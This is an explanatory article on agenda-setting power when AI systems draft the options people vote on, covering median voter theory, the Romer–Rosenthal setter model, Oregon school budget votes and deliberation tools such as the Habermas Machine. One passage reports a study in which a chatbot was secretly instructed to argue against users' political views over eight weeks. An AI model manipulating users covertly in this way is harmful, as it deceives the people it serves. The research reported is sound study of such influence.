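# Agenda-Setting Power in AI-Generated Policy Menus

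## What a policy menu is and why choosing the options is a power

Agenda-setting power is the ability to influence a collective decision by controlling what people get to vote on. Political scientists and economists have studied it for decades in committees, legislatures and referendums. It also arises when an artificial intelligence (AI) system draws up the options. Suppose a city council asks an AI system for ways to use an empty site beside the railway station. The system proposes selling the land to a developer, leasing it to a supermarket or building a car park. The councillors debate the options and vote for the lease. Most would have preferred a public park to any of the three, but the list didn't include one and the council's procedure allowed no additions. Nobody threatened or deceived the councillors, and the clerk counted the votes correctly.

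The council ends up with a supermarket whether the system omitted the park by accident or the officials who wrote its instructions asked only for options that raise revenue. Deliberate exclusion deserves more blame than an accidental omission.

### The basic terms

A *menu* is the set of options put to a vote, together with their wording and order. The *setter* is the person, office or AI system that decides what is on the menu. In the council's case, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text, wrote the list. The *operator* is the body that deploys the system and controls its instructions, inputs and settings. If the operator told the model to look for revenue, the operator is at least partly the setter too. *Ratification* is the formal vote by which a legislature or electorate approves or rejects what is on the menu.

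The *reversion point* is the outcome voters get if they reject every option. It is usually the status quo, but not always. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending, where a "no" might mean last year's budget or no money at all. It points out that the law generally fixes this fallback and the agenda setter cannot change it. The term "reversion point" appears in the follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979).

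A setter's power over the result also depends on whether voters can change the menu. Under a *closed rule* they can only accept or reject a proposal, and under an *open rule* they can amend it. Real procedures often fall between the two. *Special Rule Types*, a short guide from the US House Rules Committee, describes two intermediate kinds. A modified-open rule allows amendments but may require members to have them printed in advance, or may limit the total time for considering them. A structured rule allows only the amendments it specifies, so whoever writes the rule also chooses the menu of amendments. Voters in a referendum normally face a closed rule, because the ballot gives them no way to propose amendments.

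An open rule would have helped the council only if some councillor had thought of the park and had the time to propose it. Both are less likely when an AI system produces a long, finished-looking document shortly before a meeting.

A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If the park would beat each of the three listed options in a majority vote of councillors, it is the Condorcet winner among the four. There can be at most one, because two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other. There may be none, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (a *majority cycle*).

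### Five voters on a line

We can measure how far a setter has moved a result only if we know what would have happened without the setter. Suppose five voters must agree on a level of spending, and their preferred levels are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Given any two proposals, each voter chooses the one closer to their preferred level.

The voter at 50 is the *median voter*, with two voters below and two above. Take any proposal lower than 50. The voters at 50, 65 and 80 are all closer to 50 than to the lower figure, so 50 gets at least three votes out of five. Against any proposal higher than 50, the voters at 20, 35 and 50 supply the majority. Some particular contests:

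| Rival to 50 | Voters who prefer 50 | Voters who prefer the rival | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35, 50, 65, 80 | 20 | 50 wins, 4–1 |
| 40 | 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35 | 50 wins, 3–2 |
| 65 | 20, 35, 50 | 65, 80 | 50 wins, 3–2 |
| 90 | 20, 35, 50, 65 | 80 | 50 wins, 4–1 |

So 50 is the Condorcet winner. This is a case of the median voter result, which the economist Duncan Black proved for committees in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948). The proof requires only a fairly weak condition, that preferences are *single-peaked*. This means the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. A voter can still dislike an option 10 above their favourite more, or less, than one 10 below it.

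*Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), a seminar presentation on the proof, describes some of its consequences. The exact shape of anyone's preferences doesn't affect the winner. If the voter at 80 wanted 500 instead, the median would still be 50. Nor can any voter or group get a result they like better by voting against their real preferences. With an even number of voters, the two middle positions can tie, and Black has a chair break the tie.

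The figure of 50 can therefore serve as a benchmark. Suppose the voters must choose among 65, 75 and 90. They will choose 65, which beats each of the other two by four votes to one. But 50 would have beaten 65 by three to two. The menu has raised spending by 15, even though every voter freely voted for what they preferred among the options offered.

The benchmark identifies what a majority would settle on if every option could come to a vote, which is not necessarily the best policy. It ignores how strongly people feel, so it would be the same even if the two voters at the low end would suffer badly from any spending above 35. It also depends on the options lying on a single line. A council that must decide both how much to spend and how to divide the money between buses and libraries faces two dimensions, and Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's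 conclusion does not extend to such cases. As a partial substitute, they show that under certain conditions on how preferences are spread, no rival can win a 64% majority against the outcome that the mean voter likes best. This is much weaker than beating every rival by simple majority, and it leaves a setter more room to influence the result.

### Where the options come from

Black's proof takes the motions as given. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions," he wrote. This was harmless for his purposes, because he wanted to know which of them would win. But the median voter result therefore predicts spending of 50 only if somebody proposes 50.

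Romer and Rosenthal asked whether anybody will propose what the median voter wants. They observe that the usual argument for expecting the median outcome relies on competition between candidates, each of whom has a reason to offer what the median voter wants, since otherwise the other will. But in many public decisions, a school superintendent or a spending committee puts one budget to the voters, and no rival can propose another. The median voter cannot hold out for their preferred budget of 50, because no one with the right to propose it intends to. Romer and Rosenthal compare this to a monopoly, with "barriers to entry" that keep others from proposing alternatives.

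Two decades earlier, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had made a broader claim. Opponents in politics, unlike those in a student debate, rarely agree beforehand on what the question is, because the choice of question favours one side. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) concluded that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." He had in mind which conflicts a political system takes up at all, as well as the items on a ballot. He offered the idea as a way of looking at politics and said it could not be proved, so "supreme" is hard to test. The five-voter line supports the more modest claim that control over the options can change the outcome while preferences and voting rules stay fixed, and that in simple cases one can say by how much.

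Generative AI is especially relevant to the barriers to entry. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same gap in classical theory, which assumes a small, predetermined set of alternatives. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, their example, voters could not choose an arrangement between staying in the European Union and a clean break with it, because the ballot did not specify one. Such an arrangement might have had much more support, but a two-option ballot could not show whether it did. Fish and colleagues argue that LLMs can help by writing new alternatives that nobody had anticipated and that people with different views can accept.

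A serious point in favour of AI-drafted menus is that LLMs make proposals easier to draft. Drafting a workable proposal used to take expertise and staff, and many options probably never reached a vote because no one with those resources wanted them. However, Romer and Rosenthal describe a different barrier, the exclusive right to put a proposal before the voters, and easier drafting does not remove it. A thousand generated options are of little use to the voter at 50 if the operator forwards only three, all above 60.

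### Two other kinds of influence

"Agenda-setting" also refers to influence over which subjects the public thinks about. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw (1972), *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, what they saw as the key issues. They also measured how much space and prominence the newspapers, magazines and television news serving the town gave each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967. McCombs and Shaw noted that this correlation does not prove the media caused the voters' concerns. Editors might, for example, have been following their readers' interests.

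Influence over attention can decide whether a council discusses the empty site this year, but not which uses for the site are on the menu. Everyone in town may be talking about the site, and even about turning it into a park, while the menu lists only a sale, a lease and a car park.

Persuasion is different again because it changes what voters want. If someone convinces the voter at 50 that 60 would be better, the median moves to 60, and 60 will then win even when anyone can propose any option. Much of the public worry about AI and democracy concerns this kind of influence, and researchers have measured it fairly well. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o about a British political question shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's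 effect remained.

Those participants had agreed to the conversation as part of a survey experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic. The researchers then treated answers to a question about payments of $1,500 a month as if they were votes on a ballot proposal. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, an estimate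 too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Opportunity explains much of the difference. In the covert group, 40% of people never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to draw them towards it. A persuader needs the voter's time, and the voter may prefer to talk about something else, whereas everyone who votes has to use the setter's menu. Neither experiment tested menus, so they cannot show that controlling the options is the stronger form of influence. They do show that results about AI persuasion, whether alarming or reassuring, are little evidence of how much influence comes from controlling the options.

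Persuasion and menu control also leave different evidence. Surveys taken before and after a persuasion campaign would show a change in opinion. If a setter instead moved spending from 50 to 65 by leaving 50 off the list, the surveys would show no change, because all five voters would still want what they wanted before. To detect the setter's effect, one has to compare the result with options that were never on the ballot. In practice, persuasion and menu control can overlap, most obviously in the wording of an option, because a flattering description may change what a voter thinks of the policy as well as how the choice looks.

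### The separate powers of a setter

Control of the menu consists of several powers, and a setter can hold one without the others. Grofman's *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* distinguishes adding or deleting alternatives from changing the order in which a committee votes on them. It distinguishes both from misreporting one's own preferences, which any voter can do without controlling the menu. The simplest menu power is to make a single offer that voters must accept or reject. When there are several options, a setter may be able to choose the order of the votes or compose the list. A committee can keep the status quo without winning a floor vote by never sending a bill to the floor. Someone who is losing on one issue can add another that divides the majority. A setter may also control the wording and presentation, including how the question is phrased, where each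 option appears on the page, and which choice applies to people who do nothing. Setters often know more than voters about what the options would do, so voters may be relying on the setter's own account of the menu when they judge it.

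## How an AI system produces a list of policy options

In the railway example, the councillors received three uses for an empty site. A list like that results from a series of decisions. Somebody worded the question, somebody chose which documents the model would read, and the model or its software may have discarded several ideas before producing the final three. Any of these steps could have excluded the park.

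### Eight steps from question to ballot

There is no standard procedure for making a menu with AI. Most systems need some version of the following steps, although a single chatbot reply can combine several of them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually decides | What can disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | A problem | A question and instructions | The official who writes the prompt, within the operator's limits | Answers to questions nobody asked |
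| Choosing sources | Reports, laws, public comments | The material the model reads | The operator, or the operator's search tool | Proposals found only in other documents |
| Generating | Question, instructions, sources | A long list of candidates | The model, as its developer trained it | Ideas the model rarely produces |
| Merging | The long list | A list without near-duplicates | Software, using the operator's settings | Differences between options that look alike |
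| Scoring | The merged list, plus a goal or data about voters | A score or predicted ranking | Whoever chose the goal or trained the scoring model | Support that the model fails to predict |
| Shortlisting | The scores | A few options | Whoever chose the cut-off or voting rule | Everything below the cut-off |
| Summarising | The full options | A line or paragraph on each | The model, following instructions on length and style | Costs, conditions and exceptions |
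| Displaying | The summaries | The page that voters see | Whoever designs the page | Any sign of the rejected options |

The framing limits every later step. For instance, an instruction to look for revenue all but rules out a park. Once the model has generated its candidates, the remaining steps only remove or reword them, unless someone restarts the process.

Software often merges options by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then treating two options as the same if their numbers are close enough. Someone has to decide how close, and that decision can change the result. If the setting is loose, "a park" and "a park with fifty flats along one side" may become one option, and councillors who would support only the version with flats can no longer choose it. If the setting is strict, both stay on the list and may split the votes of people who want some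 kind of park.

Scoring can mean rating the options against a goal, such as revenue, or predicting how people will react to them. FiscalNote sells governments a tool that helps draft legislation and forecasts the outcome of bills, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Such forecasts can keep a drafter from spending time on proposals that have little chance of passing. But a drafter who drops every option with a poor forecast never finds out which of those forecasts were wrong.

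Many voters will read only the summaries. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warn in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that LLM summaries may leave out essential details or distort the intended meaning. If the one-line summary omits the supermarket's 99-year lease term, some councillors will approve a lease they would otherwise have rejected.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is one of the few systems for which researchers have described and tested nearly the whole process. It reads the opinions of a small group and writes a "group statement" meant to win as much support as possible. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The statements expressed opinions and none became policy, but the system still had to choose a few texts, out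 of many, for people to vote on.

The participants did not choose the questions. The researchers wrote 175 examples, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and had a language model generate 10,000 questions from them. They reviewed these for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to stimulate diverse discussion, which left about 5,500. This review is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but in a public consultation it would determine what people could discuss.

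Groups usually had five members, who each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words. An LLM trained on highly rated statements from earlier groups then turned the opinions into sixteen candidate statements.

A second, smaller model predicted how each member would rank the sixteen. The researchers had trained it on rankings by real participants, which they broke down into pairs (this person preferred statement A to statement B). They used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such choices into scores. If a person's predicted scores for A and B are *a* and *b*, the probability that the person prefers A is

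e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest produces the person's predicted ranking. The model bases the scores on what the person wrote, so two vague lines give it little information.

The system then holds a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots. It counts them with the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is a majority cycle, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest link. Suppose nine voters prefer A to B by 7–2, B to C by 6–3, and C to A by 5–4. A's chain to C runs through B, and its weakest link has 6 votes. C beats A with only 5, so A wins. The method also prevents very similar statements from splitting the vote, so the system has less need to merge them.

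Participants see only the winner of the sixteen candidates. In the main trials, the system repeated the process several times to produce several winners. Participants ranked these, and the Schulze method picked one, this time using their actual rankings. If a group saw four statements, the system had written 64 and discarded 60 before anyone voted.

Next, each member privately wrote a critique of the winning statement. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates, and again showed the group only the winners of simulated elections. Members ranked these, then chose between the first winning statement and the revised one. The critiques let members try to bring back something the system had left out. They resemble amendments, except that the model determines whether and how the statement changes in response.

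### What the trials found

Participants generally liked the statements. In 75 groups, the researchers randomly chose one member to mediate, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators, and the comparison had no critique stage.

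In three sets of trials, participants chose the statement revised using their critiques over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour the version they have put more work into, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that was not given them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

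The researchers also checked whether the system ignored minorities. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. On a measure based on the texts' meaning, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is good evidence that the displayed statements did not merely repeat the majority's view.

The system influenced people's opinions as well as the options they could vote for. In the first set of trials, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements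 and the direction in which opinions moved, although a test of this size could have missed a small effect.

We can learn little from these results about statements that the system never wrote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. Much of the system's success therefore came from choosing among candidates that participants could not see. The paper also acknowledges that the system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse, beyond avoiding exact repeats. If all sixteen candidates are versions of the same compromise, even a perfect voting rule will select that compromise.

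Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. If a model predicts a participant's ranking incorrectly, the wrong ranking in effect counts as that person's vote, and they cannot see it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

### Polis and other ways to divide the work

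On Polis, an online consultation platform, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Machine learning groups participants who vote similarly and highlights where the groups agree or differ. The organisers still have considerable control because they choose the seed statements that start the discussion and can moderate what participants submit.

A resident who wants a park can type "Turn the station site into a park" into Polis, and if the moderator allows it, others will vote on those words. With the Habermas Machine, the resident can only mention the park in an opinion and hope that the model uses it. The resident has a fair chance of noticing if a Polis moderator rejects the statement, but would have no way to know if the Habermas Machine included the idea in a candidate that was then discarded.

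*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer platform, a public website where AI agents interview their users, then write candidate statements and rank them on the users' behalf. The paper treats who writes the candidates and who chooses among them as separate design decisions, and on this site the agents do both. Users can correct their agents at any time, but of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Letting people correct the menu may therefore do little to protect them if they have to look for the errors themselves.

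### Who holds the power

At least four things could explain why an option is missing from an AI-generated menu: the developer's choices, the operator's choices, the official's prompt and the model's learned tendencies.

The developer trains the model, usually long before anyone asks it about a particular site or law. Summerfield and colleagues point out that developers have to decide when a model should take sides and when it should present conflicting views. Governments often depend on outside companies to develop the models they use. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh (2026) gives several examples, including GovGPT, a chatbot for Swiss officials that builds on a model from Meta, and Redbox, a British chatbot that used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer has probably never heard of the council's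 empty site, but its choices can affect thousands of menus at once.

The operator has more direct control. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions, connects the documents and decides how many options go forward. It can also switch to another developer. Redbox had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the British government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free.

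The official who types the prompt may not control any of that, but still decides what to ask. Training materials often encourage officials to add context, such as which minister will read the answer. This context can greatly change the answer. In one of Marsh's small tests, naming a different politician reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence supported.

Finally, a model can have tendencies that nobody chose. In one discussion on the Habermolt site, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. If a model tends to suggest car parks before parks, the council's list will reflect that even if the developer, the operator and the official are all neutral.

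An observer can sometimes tell why an option is missing. If the model's output included a park and the final list omits it, the operator's filters or staff removed it. If a park appears as soon as someone rewords the question, the original wording caused the omission. If it appears only when the operator switches to another company's model, the cause probably lies in the first model's training, though it may be impossible to say whether the developer intended it. Switching models can miss a problem, since different models may omit the same options.

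### Current use in governments and parliaments

Some ministers have described using chatbots to develop ideas. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He said he asks for two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions, which included specific wording, "astonishing".

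These accounts show that AI can contribute to the thinking behind a proposal, but not whether AI changed any proposal. The prompts would be better evidence, but few are public. The British government released seven of the prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, including one asking for podcasts he might appear on. Marsh reports that the government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

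Four congressional staffers involved in drafting told Politico that using AI to write legislative text was becoming routine in the US House of Representatives, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills, has to correct these drafts. One person who has advised the office said that fixing AI-written bills took longer than writing them from scratch. The mistakes can change what a bill does. For example, defining "state" as only the fifty states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

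It is unclear how many such bills there are. Requests to the office were 72% higher in the first 60 days of the current Congress than in the same period of the previous one, but only 5.7% higher over 13 months. Neither figure separates AI-written requests from others. Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be written entirely by AI, but staff who use AI tend not to mention it. One congressional aide who uses Claude for several parts of his job told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he did not know all the rules.

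Even before AI made drafts easier to produce, most were never introduced. In the previous Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced.

State legislatures use AI as well. In South Dakota, the head of the state's legislative research council told The Economist (2026) that lawyers, editors and researchers still check bills that AI helped to draft. In Iowa, the House and the governor's office used an AI program to evaluate and track bills during the 2025 session (Marchel Hoff, *Iowa Legislature used AI program for 2025 session*, 2025).

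The European Parliament is rewriting its rules on the use of AI. On 4 November 2026 its president, Roberta Metsola, warned members that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a real debate with colleagues. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials had seen a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist. The planned rules would require people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check their work before sending it out. Staff must already label AI-assisted work, but members need not. Binding members may require a change to the rules of procedure.

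Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, said that members must still draft and review laws themselves, though AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments. This sorting could have more influence than it seems to, because if staff read only one amendment from each group the software creates, the grouping determines which differences they see.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and the government said that AI would help write new laws and regularly suggest changes to existing ones. A system that suggests which laws to change influences which issues officials consider, as well as how laws are worded. Its power depends on how often officials look beyond its suggestions.

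In the abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni argues that AI can help legislatures acquire, organise, analyse and compare knowledge, but that legislative judgment should stay with democratically authorised institutions. That judgment includes balancing competing interests and taking responsibility for the direction of the law. The Library of Congress plans a $5.4 million AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for Congress's research service. The platform fits on the knowledge side of Zamboni's division, going by the description in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

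Shortlisting is harder to classify, because reducing sixty proposals to three organises information but also involves a judgment about which interests deserve a vote. A practical test is whether the people responsible for the menu can see what the system rejected and put it back. By that test, AI mostly assists in the American and European cases, where it suggests ideas, drafts text and sorts documents, while elected members and their staff decide what to put forward. The Habermas Machine, however, selected what its participants voted on. A minister who takes a chatbot's three ideas to cabinet without looking for others has also let the system select, even though the official record will show only the minister's proposal.

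## One proposal against the status quo

A council may start with sixty machine-written drafts but vote on a single motion, which members can only pass or reject. In 1978, Romer and Rosenthal worked out how much an agenda setter can gain from such a vote. Their setter knows what the voters want, makes one offer and tries to get as much spending approved as possible. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe a bigger budget is good for the community.

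### The highest budget that will pass

The five voters again have preferred spending levels of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The median is *m* (here 50), the reversion point is *q* and the setter's preferred level is *s*. In this example, *q* is below *m* and *s* is above it.

If *q* is 30, a "no" vote leaves the median voter 20 below the level they want. They will therefore put up with a proposal that is as much as 20 too high, which means 70. In general, the median voter accepts anything up to *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*. The voters who want more than the median voter will accept that figure too, which makes a majority. At any higher figure, the median voter and everyone below vote no and the proposal fails. The setter has no reason to ask for more than *s*, so the best proposal is

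the smaller of *s* and 2*m* − *q*.

Here are three cases in which the setter wants 90:

| Reversion point | Limit (2*m* − *q*) | Proposal | Vote yes | Vote no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35 |

In each case the median voter is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes. If they voted no, the setter would only have to propose slightly less. The proposal always passes by three votes to two, so the vote count doesn't show how far the setter has moved the result. In the last case, 90 passes even though all five voters would prefer 80.

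The setter has less to gain when the reversion point is above the median. If it is 70, four of the five voters would reject any increase. They would welcome a cut, but the setter doesn't want one and proposes nothing, so spending stays at 70. If the reversion point is 95, even the setter wants a cut. The setter proposes 90 and wins unanimously, although four of the five voters would have preferred 50. If the reversion point is 50, no proposal can beat it.

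The formula assumes that a voter minds overspending by 10 exactly as much as underspending by 10. Without that assumption, the limit changes, and the voter whose support the setter needs may not be the median voter. Romer and Rosenthal give an example with three voters in which the decisive voter changes several times as the reversion point improves. They also prove, without the assumption, that lowering a reversion point already below the median never reduces the budget that the setter can get approved.

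### Why a bad fallback helps the setter

On the five-voter line, lowering the reversion point by one raises the budget by one, until the setter gets the budget they want. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would choose its size regardless of the old one's condition. In the model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend.

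Oddly, this means voters can benefit when officials can spend more without their approval. If the law let the setter spend 45 without a vote, rather than 10, the final budget would fall from 90 to 55, and every voter except the one at 80 would be better off. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to a 1976 bill in Congress that would have required federal programmes to be reviewed from a base of zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but if committees were too busy to examine each budget closely, an agency running a programme that most members wanted to keep could use the threat of a zero budget to get more money.

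Control over the fallback is therefore a form of agenda power. Romer and Rosenthal's setter lacks it, but in less formal settings whoever drafts the options may also decide, or at least describe, what happens if voters reject them all. Councillors will accept a worse lease on the railway site if they believe that rejecting it will leave the site fenced off for ten years than if they expect new offers next month. An AI system that writes "the site will remain derelict" under the heading "no action" can increase the setter's power without changing any of the proposals. These councillors are comparing two outcomes, so the effect doesn't depend on the psychological pull of defaults.

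### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon provided an unusually good test because the size of the fallback owed little to what current superintendents or voters wanted. The state's constitution let each school district raise a certain amount without a vote, and the district fell back on that amount if voters rejected a larger one. The amount was based on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. By 1971 it had grown to about 25 times the original base, but many districts had a tiny base or none. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year.

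The threat in these votes was often explicit. The state's schools superintendent, Verne Duncan, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that officials used to say, "if you don't vote for the levy, we're going to close the schools." He said the threat had worked until a recession made voters less willing to pay. Several districts closed their schools after a levy failed.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on their 1971–72 budgets. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil. After allowing for family income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of pupils per family, they estimated that the setter's threat was strongest when the fallback was below about $211 per pupil, roughly the minimum needed to keep schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed 14.3% more spending than districts just above it.

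This supports the model's main prediction. The 14.3% figure compares setters who had a strong threat with setters who had a weaker one. Both groups may have obtained larger budgets than the median voter wanted, so the figure doesn't measure the full excess.

Voters' beliefs about the fallback mattered too. Districts received state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, whether or not the budget passed, but voters behaved as if they were unaware of about 97% of it. Ladha and colleagues estimated that the aid raised proposed spending by roughly 30% and did not reduce local taxes. If voters had counted the aid, nearly all districts would have been above the $211 threshold.

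Later work complicates these estimates. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986. They agreed that large districts used low fallbacks to get more money than the median voter wanted. But they found that these districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. A superintendent in a small district may know many voters personally, which could make exploiting them harder.

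What the median voter wants is also hard to measure. Ladha and colleagues used median family income to help estimate it. Brunner and Ross (2009) examined two California referendums on school funding rules and reported evidence of "ends against the middle", a pattern in which rich and poor voters side with each other against middle-income voters. Where that happens, the voter with the median income is not the median voter on spending.

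The strongest evidence comes from a rule change in May 1987, when Oregon voters let school districts keep levying as much as voters had last approved (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*). Losing a budget vote no longer meant closing the schools. Figures in The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) indicate that 37 districts had fallen back on this "safety net" by late September after losing votes. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compares votes before and after the reform and finds that it sharply limited setters' ability to use the threat of a low fallback to win approval for large budgets. Other things in Oregon also changed in those years, but the researchers could observe the same state before and after it raised the reversion point.

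### When the setter is unsure what voters want

Real setters have to guess the limit. Suppose the reversion point is 0 and the setter wants 100. The setter thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the median voter wants 70 and a one-in-four chance that they want 40. For simplicity, the median voter is the only voter and accepts a proposal when indifferent between it and the reversion point.

| What the setter offers | Result if the median voter wants 40 | Result if the median voter wants 70 | Average |
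| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only 100 | 0 (rejected) | 100 | 75 |
| Only 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A choice of 40 or 100 | 40 | 100 | 85 |

The setter does best by offering a choice. If the options are 40 and 100, a voter who wants 70 is equally far from both and has no reason to prefer the lower one, while a voter who wants 40 now has an option they can accept.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, work out the best menu for a setter who doesn't know the voter's ideal point. Sometimes it contains every level from the status quo up to the setter's favourite, so the voter can often pick exactly what they want. This is best for the setter if, for example, the voter's ideal point is more likely to lie near the status quo than near the setter's favourite, because a veto is then a serious risk. If the ideal point is more likely to lie near the setter's favourite,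 the setter may do best to offer only that favourite. In intermediate cases, the setter may offer a range with a minimum, such as anything from 60 to 100.

A setter therefore gives voters less choice when they are more likely to accept a proposal, and more choice when the setter is more averse to risk. So a long menu may show that the setter fears a veto, and a short one may come from a setter who is confident of winning.

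A setter does not always gain from a longer menu. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) tests a theory that predicts Oregon boards would offer only one budget even when they could put two on the same ballot. A second, smaller budget can give voters an alternative to the one the setter wants.

### Trying again after a defeat

Suppose the setter can make only one offer at a time but can make another after a rejection. This might help the voters, because if the setter opens with 100 and will settle for 80 later, a patient voter who wants 70 will reject the 100 and wait.

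*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) describes a way around this, called leapfrogging. In our example, the setter first offers just under 40. A voter who wants 40 accepts, but a voter who wants 70 rejects it, expecting an offer of 100 next, which they like about as much. The setter learns from the rejection that the voter wants 70, and can now insist on 100. The voter accepts because the alternative is 0. If both sides are patient, the setter does almost as well as with the two-option menu.

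Ali and colleagues show that under some conditions the setter may instead start with a high proposal and quickly lower it, leaving many voters with nearly what they want. The result depends on what each side expects the other to do, and unfavourable expectations can leave the setter worse off than a single final offer would. The analysis extends to committees if members know one another's preferences and the setter learns only whether each proposal passed. A typical referendum meets neither condition, since voters don't know everyone else's preferences and officials publish the count.

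The Oregon districts followed neither pattern closely. They could hold several votes a year, up to eight under some versions of the law. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first attempt, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. After the first defeat, 16 of the 42 losing districts proposed exactly the same budget again. Three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that setters learned from the size of a defeat.

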